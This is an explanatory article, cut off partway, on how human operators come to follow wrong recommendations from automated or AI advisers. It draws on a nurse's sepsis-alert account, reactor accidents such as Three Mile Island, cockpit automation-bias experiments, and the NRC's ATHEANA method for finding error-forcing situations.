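# Finding the situations in which human operators act on wrong AI recommendations

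## What over-reliance is and what a scenario search looks for

Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation from an automated system. It can happen to any operator, meaning anyone who makes or carries out decisions with such a system at hand, such as a pilot, a nurse, a radiologist, a reactor operator or a member of a weapons crew. An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends a diagnosis or an action for the operator to accept or reject. A scenario search is an attempt to identify, before any accident, the situations in which wrong advice is likely to mislead a competent operator. Nuclear safety analysts did much of the early work on scenario searches in the 1990s, for control rooms without AI.

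Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* recounts a small-scale example of the problem from Adam Hart, a nurse for 14 years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Hart was listening to the ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection for which early treatment is critical. The charge nurse told him to room the patient at once, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, so a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and told him to give the fluids anyway, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, which raised her blood pressure without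 adding fluid.

This is one nurse's account. The hospital declined to comment on the case and described AI as "one of the many tools that supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) dates the case only to "a few years" before the article came out in February 2026. The woman may have had sepsis, as the alert indicated. Hart objected to the treatment that the protocol attached to the alert, so the advice in this case was the alert and the treatment together. The contrary evidence was in plain view on the patient's chest, but the instruction stood until a doctor happened to overhear. If the doctor had been in another room, or the nurse had been new to the job, the patient might well have been given the fluids.

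### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

The opposite failure is under-reliance, or rejecting advice that is right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) use the term "appropriate reliance" only for an operator who can tell right advice from wrong and acts accordingly. The older terms for over-reliance and under-reliance, "misuse" and "disuse", come from research on automation in general.

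All of these terms describe behaviour. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish over-reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. A nurse can distrust an alert and still over-rely on it because the protocol leaves no choice but to obey it. Trust questionnaires are therefore poor predictors of who will follow a bad recommendation, but behavioural measurements are fairly scarce. Raees and Papangelis screened 729 search results and kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what participants did. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22, so figures from this literature may not apply to nurses or reactor crews.

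One explanation for over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to let automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, adds that the lack of a warning can have the same effect as advice, because a reviewer may take it as evidence that nothing is wrong when the system may be unable to detect the problem. A related tendency is complacency, in which people with several tasks stop watching an automated one. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), both experts and beginners are prone to complacency, and simple practice does not cure it. Over-reliance can also come from a rule that demands compliance or a lack of time to check, so the charge nurse in Henderson may have had no automation bias.

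### Two meanings of "error of commission"

Automation researchers and reactor safety analysts both divide errors into omission and commission, and they mean different things by it.

The psychologist Linda Skitka studied automated aids for NASA in a simulated flight task. In *Automation*, she defines an omission error as missing a problem because the aid didn't detect it, and a commission error as following an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. An action can be a commission error whether or not it causes harm, so a participant who pressed the wrong button on the aid's instruction had made one.

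The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2005) defines an error of commission as an overt, unsafe action that changes the plant's configuration and leaves it in a worse state, such as shutting off running safety-injection pumps. An error of omission is the failure to take a required action, such as starting the auxiliary feedwater equipment. Both definitions start from the state of the plant, and neither involves advice. In the standard example, the accident at Three Mile Island, the operators had instruments but no adviser, and they stopped the flow of cooling water into the reactor because they mistakenly believed the system was full.

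The two schemes can classify the same event in opposite ways. Suppose a computer wrongly recommends leaving a standby pump off, and the operator agrees. Skitka would call this an error of commission because the operator followed wrong advice, while the NRC would call it an error of omission because the plant needed the pump and nobody started it. Anyone who uses an error rate from one literature in the other needs to check which sense of the terms it is based on. The risk of a mix-up is growing, because Stein's paper, written for a nuclear safety conference, uses the terms in the automation researchers' sense.

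For AI advisers, the searches that matter look for cases that fit both meanings, where a person takes a harmful action because of wrong advice. Giving fluids to the woman in Henderson would have been such a case.

### Four outcomes

Suppose an AI adviser answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a fracture, and a human operator follows or rejects each answer. In 1,000 cases, the adviser is wrong 50 times. The operator follows 30 of the 50 wrong answers and rejects 95 of the 950 right ones.

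| | Operator follows | Operator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 855 (correct decision) | 95 (under-reliance) | 950 |
| Advice wrong | 30 (over-reliance) | 20 (error caught) | 50 |

The operator accepted 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 60%, and rejected 95 of the 950 correct ones, an under-reliance rate of 10%. The question has only two answers, so rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer. Together, the operator and adviser were right in 855 + 20 = 875 cases. That is 75 fewer than the adviser alone would have gotten right, because the operator corrected 20 errors but introduced 95.

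An over-reliance rate of 60% is plausible. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's two best candidate answers, on questions where the model had low confidence, adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. By contrast, in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which concerns court rulings against defendants who never responded, people with an AI assistant generally did better than people or the AI alone, although they over-relied on it a little across the legal requirements they were checking.

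Accuracy is still a poor guide to over-reliance. A second operator who follows 40 of the 50 wrong answers and rejects 85 of the right ones would also get 875 cases right (865 + 10), but with an over-reliance rate of 80% instead of 60%. An operator who followed every recommendation would get 950 right and catch none of the wrong answers. More generally, Mishra and colleagues point out that team accuracy can rise because operators accept more good advice or because they get better at spotting bad advice, and that the total does not show which.

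The operator might have given some of the 30 wrong answers even without the advice. To exclude such cases, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter scheme, which records the person's decision before and after the advice and counts over-reliance only when someone abandons a correct first decision for the adviser's wrong one. Suppose the operator in the table started with the same wrong answer as the adviser in 12 of the 50 cases and kept it. The operator then had a correct first answer in the other 38 cases and gave it up in 18 of them, so the rate drops from 60% to 47%. The stricter rate is a better measure of the advice's effect, but the looser one is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, because it includes the 12 errors that the adviser and operator shared, which also went uncorrected.

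### An error rate and a dangerous situation

Both figures are averages over a set of cases, so they don't show where the harm occurs. In Skitka's flight task, participants with the automated aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 out of 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it, so the aid helped overall. But on the six occasions when the aid gave a directive that the other instruments contradicted, participants followed it an average of 3.92 times, even though they knew those instruments were always accurate.

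Over-reliance can be even more concentrated in particular situations. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examined teams of people who answered questions with help from two AI systems. Wrong advice misled the teams in only 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. When both systems agreed on the same wrong answer, the figure rose above 10%. Someone who saw only the 1.7% would have little reason to worry, and no reason to check what happens when the two systems agree.

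The overall over-reliance rate is the sum of *w* × *o* over all situations, where *w* is the share of all wrong recommendations that arise in a given situation and *o* is the fraction of those that the operator follows. A situation with a small *w* has little effect on the total, however high its *o*. For example, suppose that 45 of the 50 wrong recommendations in the table are scattered and mostly harmless, and that the operator follows 25 of them. The other five all concern patients on dialysis, and the operator follows every one. The overall rate is 0.9 × 25/45 + 0.1 × 5/5, which is still 60%. If the hospital eliminated the five wrong dialysis recommendations, the rate would fall only to 25/45, or 56%.

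A bigger trial is an inefficient way to find those five cases. At five per thousand, a trial of 200 ordinary cases would contain one on average, and more than a third of such trials would contain none. A trial that did include one would record a single wrong decision, with nothing to show that it was part of a pattern. The NRC's guidance on errors of commission describes the same structure in reactor accidents, where the conditions that lead to an error may be improbable but the wrong action is very likely once those conditions hold.

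### What the search delivers

Most of the vocabulary for this work comes from nuclear engineering. Probabilistic risk assessment is a model of the sequences of events that can lead to an accident and how probable each sequence is. The NRC's glossary of the field reduces risk to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences might be. Human reliability analysis supplies the human part of that model by identifying the ways people might fail and estimating how probable each failure is.

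Performance-shaping factors are the conditions that make people perform better or worse. In the NRC's guidance, they include training, the suitability of procedures, the clarity of instruments, available time, workload and the habits of the crew. In Henderson, the protocol and the urgency were both such factors. When these factors combine with the state of the equipment to make a mistake likely, the NRC calls the situation an error-forcing context.

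Recovery means noticing and correcting an unsafe action before harm results. The NRC's glossary defines it more narrowly, as restoring a lost plant function by some means other than repair. If the charge nurse's instruction counts as the unsafe action, Hart's refusal and the doctor's order were the recovery. Analysts should not assume recovery will happen. Under the NRC's guidance, they can generally count it in their analysis only where there are clear cues, enough time and enough people. According to the guidance, people also find it hard to drop a first impression even when new evidence contradicts it.

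Errors of omission are comparatively easy to list, because analysts can take each step in the operating procedures and ask what happens if the crew skips it. Errors of commission are harder, because no document lists everything a crew might wrongly do. According to the NRC's guidance, many practitioners thought there were too many possibilities to manage, and risk assessments mostly left these errors out. The guidance recommends narrowing the search. When a plant changes, analysts should at least look for harmful actions that the crew might now take because of a single indication they can't check independently. Analysts should also trace where the displayed readings come from, since two readings that agree may come from one faulty sensor. Agreement within an AI's advice can also give people unwarranted confidence. Mishra and colleagues had people judge used-car prices with an AI that assessed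 the photographs and the specifications separately. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed, but people followed it more when they could see that the assessments agreed.

A finished search produces a list of situations, each with the reason it misleads operators and a way to test it. An entry drawn from the Henderson case might describe a patient with low blood pressure and failing kidneys, a sepsis alert, and a protocol that calls for fluids. The proposed reason would be that the protocol makes no exception for failing kidneys, while the urgency of the alert discourages anyone from examining the patient first. Both the situation and the reason need to be specific enough for someone to recreate the situation. To test the entry, experimenters could give one group of nurses a simulated patient with a dialysis catheter and a planted sepsis alert, give a second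 group the same patient without the alert, and count how many nurses in each group start fluids. If both groups started fluids equally often, the alert would not be what misled them, and the analysts would have to rewrite the entry. Finding out how often such patients arrive would require hospital records.

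## Reactor accidents and cockpit experiments, 1979 to 1999

Analysts began looking for misleading situations because of accidents in which trained crews took harmful actions that made sense to them at the time. The best-documented case is the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, the crew turned down the pumps that were keeping a reactor core under water, and part of the core melted. In the 1990s, psychologists deliberately produced similar errors by giving pilots and students false automated alerts in simulated flights.

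### Why the Three Mile Island crew cut the cooling

Water carried heat away from the reactor under high pressure, which kept the water from boiling. A large tank, the pressurizer, maintained that pressure. It normally held 800 cubic feet of water beneath a cushion of 700 cubic feet of steam. The control room had no gauge for the depth of water over the fuel, so operators judged it by the water level in the pressurizer.

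At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The steam generators remove heat from the reactor's cooling water, so when the pumps stopped, the cooling water grew hotter and expanded, and the pressure rose. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, and eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and shut down the nuclear reaction. *The Need for Change* (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979) describes all of this as a normal response. After thirteen seconds, the pressure had dropped far enough for the relief valve to close, but the valve stuck open and the reactor began to lose water through it.

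A light on the control panel indicated that the valve was shut. The NRC's *Representations of Selected Operational Events from an ATHEANA Perspective* explains that the light showed only whether the control system was sending the valve a signal to open, not the valve's actual position. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, a sign of escaping steam, but this valve had a history of leaking and the operators were used to high readings there. They twice attributed the high temperature to heat left over from when the valve first opened.

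As the pressure fell, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor. The operators saw that the water level in the pressurizer was high and still rising. They had learned that a leak makes the level fall, which is true of a hole almost anywhere else in the cooling system. This hole was at the top of the pressurizer, so water rose into the tank on its way out.

The operators most feared a full pressurizer. When it fills, which operators call "going solid," the steam cushion disappears, the crew can no longer control the pressure, and a pipe or valve may break. The operators had come from the US Navy's reactor program, where going solid is a major concern, and their training at the plant had not changed their minds. The plant's written procedure also limited the pressurizer level to 400 inches. Just before the crew acted, the gauge read 363 inches and was rising.

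So the crew believed that the valve was shut and the tank was nearly full, while pumps were adding up to 1,000 gallons a minute. They therefore saw the pumps as the danger, and about five minutes into the accident they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. *Report of the President's Commission* states that the core would have escaped damage if the crew had not cut the flow, even with the valve stuck open.

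The operators kept their mistaken picture of the reactor for more than two hours, despite growing evidence against it. A safety disk burst on the tank catching the escaping water. Pumps in the basement of the reactor building started up to clear a flood, and the operators switched them off. The main coolant pumps shook because there was steam in the water, so the operators stopped those too. Sensors above the core showed temperatures so high that the crew thought the sensors were faulty. The operators stopped the leak at 6:22 a.m. by closing a backup valve, but they didn't start more emergency water until 7:20. The NRC credits the eventual recovery mostly to outsiders, who did not share the crew's assumptions.

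Some of the evidence was hard to see. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, the crew could not silence the trivial ones, and the gauges for the overflow tank were on a back panel. Other investigations blamed operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the crew's actions turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but traced those actions to poor training, confusing procedures, the layout of the control room and a failure to pass on lessons. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the plant's steam system, had studied an earlier event in which operators mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. He warned that the same mistake could be very serious in other circumstances and urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. The dangerous situation could therefore be identified in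 advance, and he had more or less done so.

The crew overruled an automatic system that had correctly started the emergency pumps, and they relied on a valve light that was wrong. The accident was therefore not simply a case of over-reliance on automation. More trust in automation would have kept the pumps running but would not have helped with the light, while more suspicion would have helped only with the light.

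### Davis-Besse and Crystal River

After the accident, the industry rewrote its emergency procedures so that crews could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first having to identify the type of accident. Similar trouble kept occurring. On June 9, 1985, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, lost all the water supply to its steam generators. *Context and human reliability analysis* (Dougherty, 1993) describes in detail what the crew did next.

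An operator went to a back panel to start the backup pumps by hand. The panel had ten buttons in five pairs. He pressed the top pair, for low steam pressure, when he needed the fourth pair, for low water level. The control system reacted as though a steam pipe had broken and sealed off both steam generators, so no water could reach them. The operator had little training on the panel and had never used it, and the simulator used to train Davis-Besse crews did not have one. The company had already told the NRC that it planned to improve the panel's layout.

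The assistant shift supervisor noticed the error and tried within three minutes to correct it, but the backup pumps still did not work. He then began connecting a small electric pump. Meanwhile the steam generators boiled dry, and the procedure now called for "feed and bleed," a last resort in which operators open the relief valves, let the reactor's water pour out into the building, and pump in more. This would have cooled the core, but it would also have contaminated the building and shut the plant for a long time. The shift supervisor held off because his assistant had nearly finished connecting the electric pump, which then worked.

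The NRC kept Davis-Besse closed for 14 months because of the incident, while the company rewrote its procedure to match what the supervisor had done. Dougherty calls the delay both the best available action and an unsafe act. Anyone who hunts for dangerous errors by looking for departures from procedure would flag the supervisor's decision, which turned out well, along with the wrong buttons, which did not. (Analysts later used the same event to compare search methods.)

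A third case is closer to Three Mile Island. On December 8, 1991, while the Crystal River plant in Florida was starting up, a valve that sprays water into the pressurizer stuck partly open. The panel showed it as closed, though the outgoing crew had told the operators at the start of the shift that the valve's indicator was giving trouble. Pressure fell, and the crew could not explain why. According to the NRC, they decided early that the reactor was cooling down, and nobody questioned it. They raised the power to compensate. When the pressure approached the point where emergency injection starts, they bypassed the safety system for six minutes, against procedure, because they expected to fix the problem shortly. Supervisors ordered them to remove the bypass. Injection started, and the crew stopped it for a time because they were afraid of overfilling the pressurizer. The event ended when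 a supervisor suggested closing another valve on the spray line in case it helped.

### What risk assessments left out

Risk assessments of the period mostly left out actions like these. *Philosophy of ATHEANA*, by Bley, Cooper and colleagues, describes a search method that the NRC sponsored. The paper contrasts the assessments, which dealt mainly with steps that operators skip, with real incidents, in which operators often made matters worse by doing something that nobody required.

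In 1995 the NRC's office for operating data counted 14 events in the previous 41 months in which operators had wrongly bypassed or defeated safety features, or about one every three months across the US industry. This was more than a decade after reforms that should have fixed the problem. None of the events became another Three Mile Island, so the count is a better measure of how often crews did this than of how much damage to expect from it.

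The usual methods of estimating human error were also a poor fit. Dougherty describes one family of methods that splits a task into small steps and gives each a failure rate, and another based mainly on time. In the time-based methods, the estimated chance of failure drops steeply as the time available exceeds the time people typically need, and it becomes implausibly small once a crew has more than three to five times as long as it needs. One published version put the typical response time at about four minutes. The Three Mile Island crew took 142 minutes to close the backup valve, about 35 times as long, while acting on a wrong explanation. A time-based method would have treated their failure as nearly impossible.

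Dougherty proposed starting instead from context, meaning the signals the crew receives, the procedures in force, who is doing what, and what the operators believe and want. In his example, feed and bleed, he set out the crew's goals and the decisions in the order they would arise. An analyst using the older approach might enter a generic failure such as "crew circumvents procedure" and look up a number for it. The instruction to flood the building comes while the crew is still trying to restore the normal water supply, expects to succeed, and knows that obeying will close the plant for months. This analysis let Dougherty describe a specific error, in which a crew delays feed and bleed because its backup pumps often fail on the first try and its members doubt that the last resort will work. A plant could respond by, for example, improving the pumps or showing crews that feed and bleed does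 work.

Dougherty thought analysts could predict the outward course of an event and, to some extent, what the operators knew. He thought they could hardly predict how the operators would reason, and could not predict their moods at all. Simulators were an imperfect check. Crews hesitated to use feed and bleed in early simulator sessions and later stopped hesitating, but Dougherty suspected that they might still be reluctant to use it outside the simulator, because operators don't fail exams for being too cautious.

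Dougherty also compared Three Mile Island with a 1978 incident at the Rancho Seco plant in California, in which a technician dropped a light bulb behind a panel and cut the power to a group of instruments. The operators lost several important readings at once but handled the emergency without error. Dougherty suggests that an obvious loss of information puts a crew on guard, while a subtle fault may leave a mistaken belief in place. If he is right, a plausible wrong reading is more dangerous than a missing one, but he labels the idea speculation, and it rests on a handful of events.

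Researchers disagreed over which situations deserved attention. The psychologist David Woods had criticised risk analysts for studying textbook accidents, with one fault and working instruments. Dougherty replied that adding instrument failures to an already rare accident made it rarer still, and so of little interest for risk. Bley and colleagues argued instead that unusual conditions within an accident might account for more operator failures than random slips in the standard version. Who is right depends on how often the unusual conditions occur and how often they lead to errors. Suppose that crews make a certain error once in 1,000 ordinary emergencies, and that one emergency in 100 has a misleading instrument that produces the error half the time. The misleading cases add 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the chance of error per emergency, about five times as much as the ordinary ones. If only one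 emergency in 10,000 had a misleading instrument, Dougherty would be right.

### False and missing alerts in the cockpit

The reactor crews had instruments but nothing that recommended an action. By the 1990s, airliners had computers that diagnosed faults and showed pilots how to respond. Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka ran a series of experiments on what people do when such a system is wrong.

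In the best-known cockpit experiment, a small group of professional pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that the experimenters programmed the alerting system to give a false engine fire warning. Before the flights, they had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down.

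This was an error of commission in both senses of the term, a harmful action taken on wrong advice. The pilots were not necessarily lazy or credulous. Ignoring a real fire can destroy the aircraft, while a plane can usually land safely after its crew shuts down a healthy engine, so a pilot with no time to investigate might reasonably obey every fire alert. These pilots, however, had other indicators to check. Aviation Today offers a different explanation, that a pilot who has not been following events closely may find it easier to believe he has missed something than that the computer is faulty.

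*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, covers flights with both false alerts and missing ones. The experimenters told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Mosier and colleagues found that link after the fact, so it may only mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. Pilots were also likely to "remember" cues that had not been there but that they would have expected if the alert were true. An investigator who relied on interviews after an accident could therefore wrongly conclude that the crew had checked the alert.

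Skitka studied students so that the groups could be larger. In one experiment, 80 undergraduates did a simplified flying task: they kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid did not announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The events were identical for both groups, so the aid must have caused the difference. The two groups tracked the target equally well, so the aid did not free up attention for other work.

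The aid gave a false directive on six other events. Only one student in the automated group resisted all six, and 23% obeyed every one. On average, the group underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at 82% when its directives were right 94% of the time. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map tended to obey more false directives (a correlation of 0.66).

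Skitka's next experiment tested several safeguards on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs, and only one reduced errors. A second crew member did not reduce errors of either type, and neither did a display that added the word "Verify" to each directive. Students told that they could check the aid obeyed an average of 3.84 of the six false directives. Students ordered to check it obeyed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Adding an explanation of the errors people tend to make with automated aids to that order reduced the average to 2.59, still more than 40% of the false directives, but had no effect on missed events.

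Someone who obeys an alert that the other instruments contradict may never have looked at those instruments, or may have looked and decided to believe the computer. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to the other. Each student made 18 choices, and was told each time how reliable the computer and the gauges were. Skitka scored a choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01, so there was no overall preference for the computer, and most students followed whichever source was more reliable. A similar scenario about a car, with 69 other students, gave an average of −0.01. Skitka concluded that people obey false directives mainly because they do not check the other instruments.

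That conclusion may be too simple, because the written scenarios removed the workload of a busy cockpit and put the contradiction in front of the student. At Three Mile Island, the crew both missed evidence and discounted it. They overlooked the early rise in the overflow tank's level, partly because the reading was on a back panel, but they saw the high temperature in the relief pipe and explained it away. Analysts searching for situations where people fail to check should look for contrary evidence that is out of sight or takes effort to get. If people also discount evidence they have seen, the search should include readings that are easy to explain away, such as one from a valve that everyone knows leaks.

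Advice can also mislead people who have not yet formed their own view. In flight-planning studies published in the 1990s, Layton, Smith and McCoy asked airline pilots and dispatchers to reroute flights around bad weather using different versions of a computer planner. Some versions only helped people sketch and compare routes, while another proposed a route itself. When the proposed route was poor, people who saw it tended to explore fewer alternatives and were more likely to accept a bad plan. The suggestion had shaped which options they considered; they had not simply failed to read a particular gauge. If told to "verify" the suggestion, they might have confirmed that the route was possible without asking whether there was a better one.

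All of these experiments used simulations, and most of the precise figures come from students who had practised for a few minutes. Skitka's participants also knew for certain that their gauges were always right, which nobody in a real cockpit or control room can assume. Their error rates should not be applied to working pilots. The general pattern is better supported. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found automation bias in both experts and beginners, and in both teams and individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Skitka's result is compatible with that, since her training made the errors less common but far from rare.

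### From operator error to misleading situations

*An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) describes how, by the end of the 1990s, many researchers in human reliability had stopped treating errors like these as random lapses. At Chernobyl in 1986, as at Three Mile Island, the plant was in an unusual state that the operators did not understand, and they disbelieved the readings that could have corrected them. A British report after the Chernobyl explosion called the accident unique to its Soviet design and found few lessons in it for the United Kingdom, which was largely true of the physics but not of the operators' errors.

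Forester and colleagues find much the same in the 1982 Air Florida crash in Washington, D.C. Ice on a sensor made the engines appear to produce more thrust than they did. The first officer pointed out that something was wrong, but the captain took off anyway. Experienced pilots overcame the problems in simulator re-enactments. The situation was therefore more dangerous for a crew with that training than for others, so a search has to describe the people as well as the equipment.

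Hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is. Investigators who start from an accident will always find odd circumstances before it, and they rarely know how many other crews coped with the same circumstances. Simulators offer a better test because the experimenter sets up the situation before seeing what people do. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) watched reactor crews handle simulated emergencies chosen to be hard to understand. The crews' written procedures did not fully cover what was happening, so they had to work out the state of the plant for themselves. Bley and colleagues cite that study and also simulator instructors, who said they could make operators fail by choosing the right combination of plant conditions and expectations. The false engine fire experiment is similar evidence, because the experimenters chose the situation in advance and nearly every pilot made the predicted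 error.

If an instructor can construct such a situation, an analyst can try to identify it before it arises in a plant. Earlier risk assessment methods estimated how likely an operator was to make a random error under standard accident conditions. Bley and colleagues proposed estimating how likely it was that conditions would arise in which an error was very likely.

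## ATHEANA: a structured search for misleading situations, 1996 to 2007

Bley and colleagues were describing ATHEANA, short for "A Technique for Human Event Analysis." Its premise is that serious errors arise mostly in error-forcing contexts, where unusual plant conditions coincide with weaknesses in training, procedures or displays, so that the wrong action looks right. Analysts use ATHEANA to find these contexts before an accident and to estimate how often they will lead to an error.

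According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis* (2000), these errors come from mental shortcuts that usually serve operators well. An experienced operator diagnoses a fault quickly by matching it to a familiar pattern. If the event differs subtly from the familiar one, the operator may still pick the closest match and act on it. Analysts therefore look for events that resemble a routine problem but need a different response.

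The developers tried an early version of ATHEANA at a nuclear plant in 1997 and published a draft in May 1998. After outside experts criticised the draft, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a ten-step version in 2000. The NRC's *ATHEANA User's Guide* (2007) has nine simpler steps and a new way of estimating probabilities. It covers only what plant crews do after something has gone wrong. A specialist in human reliability leads the analysis, with help from a risk analyst, a simulator trainer, a senior reactor operator and an expert on how heat and water move through the plant.

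### Steps 1 to 5: the base case and its weak points

Requests for an analysis tend to be vague. In the guide's example, someone asks how safety would change if crews trained on an emergency procedure every three years instead of every year. In step 1, the analysts turn this into a question they can answer, such as how much less reliably crews would carry out the procedure. They also choose a measure of risk, such as the yearly frequency of core damage. In step 2, they decide which accidents, equipment and operating conditions to include, and may leave out classes of accident that add little to the risk.

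In step 3, the analysts describe the base case, called the "nominal scenario" in the 2007 terminology. The guide's recurring example is a loss of main feedwater, the water supply to the steam generators. The reactor shuts down as it should, but the backup feedwater pumps also fail. The crew must then start feed and bleed, the last resort that the Davis-Besse supervisor put off in 1985. The analysts write out what the operators would see and when, including the alarms and how each important reading changes. They also record the convenient assumptions behind the description: the pumps fail completely and all at once, every instrument works, and all crews perform similarly. This list is useful later because a real accident could depart from any of these assumptions.

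In step 4, the analysts define the failure and the unsafe actions that could produce it. A crew could fail at feed and bleed by not starting it in time, by letting too little water reach the core, or by stopping too early, which is an error of commission in the reactor-safety sense. Analysts treat unsafe actions separately when their causes, likelihood or consequences differ enough to affect the result. For example, if an operator wrongly turns a pump's switch to "off," the pump may restart at the next automatic signal, but if the operator pulls the switch into its locked position, the pump stays off until somebody releases the switch.

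Step 5 concerns the crew's preparation and surroundings. The guide lists 16 performance-shaping factors, from training and communication to whether the job requires a ladder, and only a few of them matter in any one case. To study the procedures, the analysts draw them as a flow chart. At each decision point they note what the crew would do, how ambiguous the choice is and how much a mistake would matter. The chart for the feedwater example contains several instructions to stop equipment. Under one of them, the crew takes the steam-driven backup pump out of service if the plant is getting too cold and an electric one is running. That is sensible in the base case, but a crew that misread its situation could follow the same instruction and lose a pump it needed.

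Operators also follow rules that appear in no procedure. The user's guide has a table of them, drawn from training, habit and "folklore." Some concern actions: a good operator acts before the automatic system does, nobody should feed water into an overheated vessel, and a pump without oil pressure or cooling should be stopped to protect it. Others concern evidence, such as the beliefs that instruments are very reliable, that a particular gauge always reads wrong, or that several parts of one system cannot fail together. People keep these rules because most of them are right most of the time. The analyst has to work out when following one would do harm.

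A companion table pairs abnormal readings with the crew's usual response. If the water level in the pressurizer is low, operators inject more water. If it is high or rising, they inject less or stop, as the crew did at Three Mile Island. If the level in the steam generators is low, they feed in more water or turn to feed and bleed. An analyst can use the table to predict what a crew will do in an accident it has misunderstood, because the crew will probably respond to the reading in the usual way.

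Memory also introduces distortions, because operators tend to recall events that were recent, frequent or similar to the present one. The guide's developers suggest that Three Mile Island may have stayed "recent" in crews' minds for many years. A simulator can also create fixed expectations if it runs an accident almost the same way every time.

The developers recommend watching crews in a simulator, because written procedures do not reliably show how crews use them. Their evidence comes from studies of pressurized thermal shock, in which sudden cooling threatens a reactor vessel still under high pressure. At one plant, a slow and methodical crew reached the relevant procedure steps only after the dangerous conditions had developed, although some members had noticed those conditions fairly early. In several cases, the crews' actions surprised the plant's own trainers. A simulator cannot reproduce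 every feature of a real emergency, so these observations are one input among several.

### Step 6: the search for deviations

In step 6, the analysts look for ways the same accident could unfold differently and become harder for the crew to handle. Each plausible variation is called a deviation scenario. *A Description of the Revised ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis)*, by Forester, Bley and colleagues, bases the search on mismatches, such as a difference between how the plant behaves and what the crew was trained to expect. The version of ATHEANA published in 2000 has four searches for mismatches.

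The first uses guide words, a technique from the chemical industry. The analysts take each feature of the base case and ask what would happen if it were larger, smaller, faster, slower, earlier, later, partial, reversed or repeated. For example, a valve that sticks fully open in the base case might instead stick partly open, close on its own, or reopen after the crew believed the problem was over. The guide words overlap, which the developers accept because it makes important cases harder to miss.

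The analysts also examine the decision points in the procedures and ask what departure from the base case would mislead the crew. A procedure might tell operators to check a condition once and never direct them back to it. In a slower accident, the condition could arise after they had passed that step or left the procedure altogether. The crew would then miss the needed action, even though each instruction was correct and they had followed it.

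Another search traces dependencies between equipment and the systems that support it, such as electric power, cooling water and compressed air. For example, a loss of direct-current power can disable controls and blank some of the indicators a crew would use to diagnose the problem. The search also covers the lasting effects of human actions before the accident, such as leaving equipment misaligned after maintenance.

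The last search is a catch-all that works in reverse. The analysts start with a catalogue of error types and operator tendencies, pick those that could produce the unsafe action, and look for plant conditions that would trigger them. If the unsafe action is cutting off emergency water, a possible trigger in the table of usual responses is a high pressurizer level. The analysts then look for conditions that could make that level high while the core is losing water, such as a leak at the top of the pressurizer. A team using this method before 1979 could have identified the Three Mile Island accident scenario.

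The 2007 guide condenses this process. Analysts study procedures and tendencies in step 5 and apply the guide words in step 6. The guide no longer includes a separate search covering support systems, but it adds one covering differences between crews.

The guide includes a catalogue of features that make a situation hard to interpret, to help with any of these searches. The catalogue draws on work by Woods, Roth, Mumaw and others, including the simulator study of difficult emergencies. Some of its entries follow.

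| Feature of the scenario | How it misleads a crew |
|---|---|
| Garden path | Strong early evidence points to a simple but wrong explanation, and the true symptoms appear later, when the crew may not notice them |
| Masking | Other people or automatic systems cover up key evidence or seem to explain it |
| Side effects | An action by the crew or an automatic system has results that nobody expected |
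| Several lines of reasoning | Different explanations all seem valid, and the crew argues over them |
| Impasse | The procedure no longer fits, or the expected people or equipment are missing |
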